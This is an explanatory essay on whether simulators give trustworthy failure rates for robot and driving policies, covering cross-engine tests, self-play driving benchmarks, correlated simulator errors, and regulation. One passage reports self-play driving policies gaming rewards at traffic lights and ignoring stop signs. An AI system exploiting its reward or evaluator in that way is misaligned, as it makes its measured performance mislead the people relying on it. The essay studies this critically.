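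In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 recorded movements, such as jumps, in one of three engines: Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim (also from Nvidia) or Genesis. A run failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded 0.5 meters at any point. They matched friction, motors, gravity and time steps across the engines as closely as they could, and did not randomize physical parameters. The table shows failure rates, converted from the published success rates.

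| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 0% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 85.7% | 4.3% | 40.0% | 96.4% |
| Genesis | 95.7% | 27.9% | 0% | 87.9% |

All three policies performed almost perfectly in the engine they were trained in and failed at least half the time in MuJoCo. The policy trained in Genesis failed 28%, 88% or 96% of the time, depending on which other engine it was tested in, so it is hard to treat any one of these figures as a forecast for a real robot. The averages come from only 14 movements and have no published confidence intervals, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

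Lei and colleagues then trained a policy in all three engines at once, as Boeing and Bräunl had proposed. In MuJoCo, its success rate was 6.4 percentage points higher than that of the policy from Isaac Gym, 52.8 points higher than that of the one from Isaac Sim and 44.3 points higher than that of the one from Genesis. Each difference implies that the policy trained in all three failed in 43.6% of MuJoCo runs. It failed in 7.1% of runs in Isaac Gym and in none in Isaac Sim, so it failed far less often in these two training engines than in MuJoCo, where it had not been trained.

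For one movement, Lei and colleagues also compared this approach with randomizing the physical parameters of a single engine. The policies trained with randomization in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo runs, while the policy trained in all three engines succeeded in 100%. A policy trained in both Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim also succeeded in 10%, so a second training engine doesn't necessarily help.

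The paper claims to prove that a mixture of simulators is closer to reality than any single one. But the proof assumes that some mixture is closer than the best single simulator, and it applies only to the best possible mixture. If one simulator matched reality exactly, mixing in the others would make training less realistic.

Lei and colleagues report that their policies succeeded in all cases on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but they don't give the number of trials. Unlike the policies in the table, those policies had also trained with randomized parameters, so the results don't show whether 43.6% in MuJoCo was too pessimistic. Neither humanoid project lets us compare numerical failure rates across the training engine, the second engine and the real world.

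Testing in a second simulator can still show that the first was too optimistic in a particular case. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a learned model of a legged robot predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. The paper measures success as the share of segments, rather than complete runs, without a failure. If a run had ten segments and each failed independently 1% of the time, nearly 10% of runs would contain a failure. Anyone comparing the figure with another study's failure rate would first have to convert it.

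### A driving policy on three benchmarks

Self-driving cars provide a test on a much larger scale. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of the policy control up to 150 road users on a map. The copies drove 1.6 billion km in total. Each had its own mix of priorities, so some drove cautiously and others tended to run red lights, and none could see the others' priorities.

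For a long evaluation in Gigaflow, the researchers reduced the random errors in the cars' movements, let the policy act more often and set every driver to put safety first. On average, a car then drove for 17.5 years and more than 3 million km before an incident. For reference, the paper cites an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But every simulated driver was an especially careful copy of the tested policy, and the conditions were easier than in training.

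The researchers also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks it had not been trained on: CARLA, nuPlan, and Waymax. CARLA uses routes of 1 to 3 km with scripted traffic and events, such as a pedestrian running into the road. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, and their runs last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 meters. On each benchmark, the policy scored higher than the best earlier systems, which had been trained or designed for that benchmark.

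| Test | What counts as a failure | Result | Failures that the researchers blame on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | An "incident", not defined in the main text | One in over 3 million km | – |
| CARLA | Infractions, including collisions, ignored signals and gridlock | – | At most 31% of infractions |
| nuPlan | Collision | 15 in 1,118 scenarios (1.3%) | None |
| Waymax | Collision | 187 in 44,097 scenarios (0.42%) | 5 scenarios (0.011%) |

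On nuPlan, nine of the 15 collisions resulted from sensor noise or an invalid start, such as another road user appearing inside the car. In four others, pedestrians who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the last two, other drivers ran red lights. Even if the policy caused none of the collisions, zero failures in 1,118 scenarios would only give an upper bound of about 0.27% on its failure rate.

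The researchers blame 104 of the Waymax collisions on the scripted cars, some of which swerved into the tested car while following their recorded paths. Another 78 runs began with a collision already in progress. Excluding those runs makes sense, because no policy could have avoided the collision. Collisions with scripted cars are harder to judge. The policy's developers judged these themselves, so they were right to publish videos of all the failures.

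By a rough conversion, the 44,097 Waymax scenarios cover less than 4,410 km, so the policy had at least one collision per 24 km and at least one avoidable collision per 882 km. The Gigaflow figure of 3 million km is more than 3,000 times the distance per avoidable collision. Most of this difference could come from the conditions, because the benchmark places the car in the middle of recorded traffic, with missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment, while the Gigaflow evaluation used careful drivers and little noise. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to optimism, or to quote the 3 million km as the policy's safety record.

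The benchmarks are good evidence that the policy learned more than how to cooperate with copies of itself. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, even the best simple policy collided in 4.59% of Waymax runs with scripted drivers, about ten times as often as the Gigaflow policy. CARLA is the least independent of training among the three benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on altered versions of synthetic maps for which they cite the CARLA paper, so the road layouts may not have been new to the policy, although the traffic and events were.

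Self-play doesn't always transfer so well. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them on CARLA and Waymax. They fell short of Gigaflow's results, and the paper suggests one reason may be that they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The policies also learned to collect rewards improperly at traffic lights, and they ignored stop signs.

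All three benchmarks are still simulators. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their work took place entirely in simulation and largely left out the cameras and software that a real car would use to detect other road users. They make no claim about how the policy would drive a real car.

### Do failures recur in other simulators?

Engineers who test driver-assistance systems often use a search to find roads on which a system fails. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) examines how many of these failures recur in other simulators. It uses BeamNG, which models a car as a deformable body, and Udacity and Donkey, which treat it as rigid. The three systems tested are neural networks that use camera images to keep a car in its lane. DAVE-2 is a conventional image network, ViT uses the transformer design common in language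 models, and TCP combines the images with a planned route.

Their method, MultiSim, searches for difficult roads in two simulators at once:

1. It generates 20 random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of five segments.
2. The system drives every road in both simulators, and MultiSim records the car's largest distance from the center of its lane. More than 2.2 meters is a failure.
3. MultiSim favors roads on which this distance is large in both simulators and differs little between them, and which do not resemble earlier roads.
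4. It combines and alters these roads to produce new ones, and repeats the process for up to six hours.

The researchers then took a sample of the failures and ran each road five times in the third simulator. They counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane in all five runs. On average, 70% of the failures from the joint search were valid, compared with 47% of those from a search in a single simulator.

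They also tested an earlier method, *digital siblings*, which searches separately in two simulators, reruns each road in the other and combines the results. With this method, 65% of failures were valid. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) introduced it to predict failures in a third simulator, a digital copy of a 1:16 scale radio-controlled car. In earlier research, three lane-keeping models had produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in the real car and the digital copy. This is some evidence that the third simulator resembles reality, although similar steering overall doesn't guarantee the same failures.

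The comparison between 47% and 70% is uneven because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in both of the other simulators, while a failure from the joint search had already occurred in two and only had to recur in the third. If a failure had a 69% chance of recurring in any further simulator, independently of the others, the valid rate would be 0.69 × 0.69 = 48% for the single search and 69% for the joint search, almost exactly the published figures. Most of the joint search's advantage may therefore come from its failures having already been checked in a second simulator. Rerunning the failures from a single search in a second simulator might give a similar valid rate, and the 65% for digital siblings is some evidence for this.

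The averages also hide large differences between systems. With BeamNG and Donkey as the search simulators, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about a quarter for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the best pair depends on whether a system's failures tend to come from control or perception, which a developer might not know in advance.

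The third simulator was held out only from the search for failing roads. All three systems had been trained to imitate an automatic driver using recordings from all three simulators. The experiment therefore tests whether roads that cause failures in the search also cause them in the third simulator, not how a policy performs in a simulator it was not trained in.

It also concerns simulator errors that make a system look worse than it is. A search for failing roads favors these errors, just as training favors errors that make a policy look better. This may be why more than half of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were not valid. Discarding the invalid failures saves engineers from repairing faults that exist only in one simulator, but it can't reveal failures that don't occur in the first simulator.

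One road in the paper, 70 meters long with two sharp curves followed by a gentle one, illustrates such a hidden failure. The same lane-keeping system stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG. A developer who used only Udacity would count this run as a success. MultiSim gives low priority to roads on which its two simulators disagree, so it would tend to pass over this road if one of the two were Udacity.

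A developer looking for optimism would have to reverse the search and reward roads that the system passes in the training simulator but fails in another. Sorokin and colleagues searched for disagreements of either kind to train a classifier that predicts them. For DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads the system passed and the roads it failed. This is expected, because a small difference in steering or friction can change the outcome of a run that only just succeeds. Training that removes a policy's safety margins produces more such runs.

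Nobody drove the 70-meter road in a real car, so Udacity may have missed a real failure, or the other two simulators may have produced a false one. BeamNG and Donkey compute the car's movements differently, which makes their agreement more convincing than that of two similar engines, but it still doesn't establish what a real car would do.

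## Shared errors, repeated use and checks against reality

The lane-keeping system leaves its lane on the 70-meter road in both BeamNG and Donkey. The matching results are good evidence only if the two simulators rarely have the same error, and simulators might share errors for ordinary reasons.

Many physics engines treat a robot as a set of rigid parts. If the parcel robot's soft tires fold against a curb, two engines that model them as hard cylinders will both get the climb wrong, even if they calculate contact forces differently. Developers also load the same 3D models into different engines. Badithela and colleagues took more than 2,100 simulated objects from RoboCasa, a public collection that includes models from Objaverse, another public collection. If a mug's handle is too thick, the mug will be too easy to grasp in every simulator that uses its file.

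Default settings spread in the same way, and anyone who keeps them also keeps their errors. *POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, turns short videos of real rooms into simulated scenes. It uses Isaac Sim's default contact settings and estimates an object's mass from a default density unless the user enters the mass.

Two world models trained on the same sidewalk recordings will lack the same rare events. If one team sets up both simulators, it will probably use the same friction measurement from one dry afternoon in each. Even a testing standard can make errors more alike. A protocol from Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in virtual crash-avoidance tests. The virtual sensors must match the real ones in position and range, but the simulations of every manufacturer who uses this allowance will omit missed detections.

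All of this makes the simulators' errors more correlated, and that correlation determines how much optimism a second simulator can remove. Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some engineers of safety-critical systems had separate teams write the same program and compared the outputs while the system ran. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Others proposed using two versions to reduce the work of testing. They would run both on many cases and accept the output whenever the versions agreed, without working out the correct answer. A developer who trusts a failure rate because two simulators agree on it reasons the same way.

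In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

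Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed on the same cases far more often than others. One program from Irvine failed 936 times, and a program from Virginia failed on 325 of the same cases, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Another Virginia program failed 71 times, and two Irvine programs each failed on all 71 of those cases. But an Irvine program with 260 failures shared none of them with any Virginia program, which is about what would be expected from independent failures. Anyone who picked two programs without testing them could not have known whether they would often fail together.

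Several students made the same mistakes in geometry. To find out whether three points lie on a line, a program can calculate the angle they form, which is either 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second one did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same parts. People who write physics engines could likewise make the same mistakes in simulating the edge of a curb.

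The experiment is limited even as evidence about software, because it used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. The experiment was also controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accuse some critics of describing their work inaccurately.

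Simulators also differ from these programs in being approximate in every case, while each program was either right or wrong on a given case. Simulator developers choose many of the approximations deliberately, and developers of different engines can choose different ones, whereas the students all had to follow the same specification. The tenfold excess of joint failures is therefore not an estimate for physics engines, but it does show that separate development is not enough to make errors independent.

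Independence is also hard to check when failures are rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Similarly, a developer who wants to check whether two simulators are wrong about the same policies needs those policies' real failure rates, and lower rates take more real trials to measure.

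### How a held-out simulator becomes a training simulator

Even a simulator with independent errors stops being held out once developers act on its results. If a policy's failure rate in simulator B is too high, they will usually change the policy and run it in B again.

Suppose they do this with 20 versions, all of which truly fail in 1% of runs, and keep the one with the lowest rate in B. As in the earlier examples, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm, and they are independent across versions. The lowest measured rate in B will typically be 0.68% among two versions, 0.45% among five and 0.28% among all 20. The developers have used B to select a policy, just as a training algorithm would, even though none of the versions trained in it.

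Watching the failed runs can speed this up. If the robot clips lampposts in B and the developers add a penalty for passing close to them, the real robot may become safer too. But if the robot tips over in B because B models its wheels as too narrow, a change that prevents the tipping may only fit the policy to B.

New random seeds do not make B held out again, just as they do not correct a training simulator's errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, run them, study the failures and revise the code. Such an agent can go through many versions without a person noticing how often it has used the simulator. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting whether the agent could inspect or query whatever judged its programs. Current reports rarely include this.

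The simplest remedy is for the developers to run one final test in B and publish the result, whatever it is. If they change the policy because of that result, they need a different held-out simulator for the next version.

A limited number of tests can also work if the developers learn little from each one. Suppose an outside examiner runs B and tells the developers only whether a policy's failure rate is below a pass mark. The developers may submit up to k versions and stop when one passes. The examiner wants at most a 5% chance of passing any policy whose true failure rate is 1% or more.

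Until a version passes, the only answer the developers ever get is "fail", so they cannot adapt their next version to B's particular errors. The chance of a wrong pass is then at most k times the chance for one version, which must therefore be no more than 5%/k:

pass mark = 1% × 10^(−0.3 × z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability 5%/k. For a single attempt, z is 1.645 and the pass mark is 0.32%. The pass mark falls to 0.20% for five attempts and 0.14% for 20. If the examiner allowed 20 attempts but kept the mark at 0.32%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one bad policy passed.

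These marks assume that the examiner knows the size of B's errors and that these errors are independent of the training simulator's errors. If the errors are correlated, the mark has to be stricter. The calculation also fails if the developers receive exact failure rates or videos, because they can then adjust the policy to B between attempts.

An examiner can keep the simulator's code, 3D models and failed runs secret so that developers can't train in it. But then outsiders can't find its mistakes, and a company whose robot fails doesn't learn why. The examiner could publish the simulator after its last use and build another for the next round, though this is expensive, and the new one might have the same errors.

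### What disagreement proves

The parcel robot in the earlier example hit something in 0.11% of runs in simulator A and 0.33% in simulator B. If both simulated the same conditions, used the same definition of failure and had enough runs, at least one of these rates is wrong, because the robot has only one real failure rate under those conditions. The disagreement doesn't show which rate is wrong, and both could be. The real rate could be 0.05% or 1%, so it would be a mistake to average the two rates or treat the higher one as an upper bound.

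A majority vote among three simulators can also give the wrong answer. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action models in three simulators and on a real robot arm, using nine tabletop tasks. When the researchers changed the lighting or blurred the images, a policy called π0.5 ranked first in both VLA-Arena and REALM, which run on different physics engines (MuJoCo and Isaac Sim). On the real arm, the best policy was GR00T N1.7, which had ranked first only in the third simulator, SIMPLER. When the researchers rearranged the objects instead, the real-arm result matched the majority rather than SIMPLER.

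The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only 45 real runs for each kind of change. The standard error of a success rate near 50% would be about 7.5 percentage points, so two similar policies could easily have ranked in the opposite order.

Disagreement between two simulators still helps developers decide what to measure. They can replay the same run in both, find the step where the results begin to differ, and test that step in reality. If the robot climbs a curb in simulator A but gets stuck on it in simulator B, they can test a real robot on a curb, which takes much less time than a thousand delivery trips.

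Mahboob and colleagues propose a method that starts with many randomized versions of a simulator and gives more weight to those that have predicted earlier real trials well, however unrealistic they look. The weighted predictions then determine how much the next real trial counts toward the estimate. The method assumes that the policy stays fixed, so the weights may be wrong if the policy is trained further.

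### Simulated and real trials side by side

Several groups have run the same tasks in a simulator and on a real robot arm to find out whether the results correlate. For SIMPLER, an early example, the developers measured properties of the real robot and edited real images into the simulated scenes to make them look like the real ones. According to Badithela and colleagues, SIMPLER's ranking of policies matched the ranking on the real robot. Those policies were trained on real data, not in SIMPLER.

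Later policies have been harder to rank with SIMPLER, as the table shows. This may be partly because SIMPLER can't provide images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which Jain and colleagues write that most recent policies use. Their own system, PolaRiS, provides these images. A user films a room for two to five minutes, and the software builds a 3D scene for Isaac Sim. They compared five policies in six such scenes, with 20 real runs of each policy in each scene.

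The correlations below are Pearson correlations between simulated and real scores across five policies. The first four rows are averages over different kinds of changes to the tasks.

| Simulator | Correlation with real scores | What the policies had learned from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | Demonstrations, for newly built tasks |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | Demonstrations, for newly built tasks |
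| REALM | 0.79 | Demonstrations, for newly built tasks |
| REALM, after fine-tuning | 0.88 | A small number of demonstrations for every task |
| PolaRiS | 0.83 | About 350 demonstrations, all from other scenes |
| LIBERO | Poor | Demonstrations from LIBERO's own tasks |

An earlier version of *PolaRiS* (Jain et al., 2025) reported a correlation of 0.9. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only five policies. For example, REALM's rank correlation with the real robot was 0.7 on tasks with unfamiliar objects, and a random ordering of five policies would do at least that well 12% of the time.

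The policies in the table imitated people's demonstrations, and none had trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator that evaluated them. Imitation does not reward a policy for succeeding in the simulator, so training does not favor policies that exploit the simulator's errors. A correlation between simulated and real success rates measured on such policies may not hold for a policy improved by reinforcement learning in the same simulator. Sharma and colleagues trained a policy that way in SIMPLER, and we can't infer from SIMPLER's record with other policies how far that policy's simulated success rate was from its real one. The nine Habitat policies had trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator that evaluated them, and the correlation between their simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 until the researchers turned off sliding.

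Among the robot-arm studies, the tests in LIBERO come closest to evaluating policies in the simulator they were trained in. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned every policy on demonstrations from LIBERO and tested it on the same 90 tasks. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of runs, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to very good. Training on the benchmark's own tasks may have hidden the differences between them. But LIBERO looks much less like the real scenes than PolaRiS does, so it might have predicted real performance badly even without that training.

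Two of the studies varied the amount of fine-tuning. In PolaRiS, a few hundred steps on simulated demonstrations improved the correlation and 1,000 steps gave consistently good results, but much longer fine-tuning made it worse. In REALM, ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was worse at predicting which changes to a task would hurt their performance most than it had been before any fine-tuning. REALM suggests that the policies may have overfitted to the simulated tasks.

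This looks like a mild form of the problem with training simulators, but there is another possible explanation. PolaRiS ran the original policies on the real robot and the fine-tuned ones in simulation. With longer fine-tuning, the policy in simulation could differ more from the one on the robot, and that alone could reduce the correlation.

### High correlation, wrong failure rate

A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still give a very inaccurate failure rate for the best one. Suppose five policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 99% of real runs. In the simulator, the first four have the same rates and the last succeeds in 99.9% of runs. The Pearson correlation is 0.99996, but the simulator understates the best policy's failure rate tenfold, at 0.1% instead of 1%. The correlation depends mainly on the large differences between the other policies, but a developer would deploy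 the best policy.

Jain and colleagues found a less extreme case when they varied friction, object masses and the robot's control settings in PolaRiS. All the policies did worse in the simulator, though nothing had changed on the real robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was still at least 0.76. They write that PolaRiS ranks policies well but could be much better at matching their actual success rates.

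To correct a rate, developers need to know the size of the simulator's error for the policy they intend to use. Badithela and colleagues measure it with their paired real and simulated trials, which give a corrected estimate:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

This formula requires no assumption about how the policy was trained, so it remains right on average even for a policy optimized in the same simulator, as long as the developers first freeze both the policy and the simulator, then draw the pairs at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. Developers can't reuse the correction from an earlier version of the policy, because further training may have increased the error.

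Simulation makes the estimate more precise only if the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. Badithela and colleagues calculated each correlation for a single policy, across different objects and starting positions. With correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, the method needed over 20% fewer real trials.

Simulated failure rates are harder to correct when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 0.1% of simulated runs and 1% of real ones, 60 paired trials will contain no real failure 55% of the time. In those cases the correction will be close to zero, and the estimate will stay near 0.1%. With no failures, the 60 real trials alone would support only a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the real failure rate. It takes about 300 real trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

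### Credibility rules for automated driving

Regulators also have to decide when to trust a simulator. On June 24, 2026, a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a regulation that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international one for fully driverless systems. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual testing tools, meet strict credibility criteria. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* also covers frameworks for assessing simulation credibility. The European Union regulates automated driving under Regulation 2022/1426, and its Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on assessing virtual testing tools.

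Showing that a simulator is credible is a different requirement from keeping training and evaluation separate. A manufacturer could show that a simulator closely matches measurements from a test track, then train the driving system in that simulator for another year and use it to calculate the final failure rate. By then, the simulator's measured accuracy might no longer apply to the way the system drives.

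A rule against this kind of optimism would require manufacturers to list every simulator they used to train, tune or select the system, and to state how many versions of the system they tried in the simulator that produced the reported failure rate. It would also require them to repeat the comparison with real driving for the version they intend to sell.
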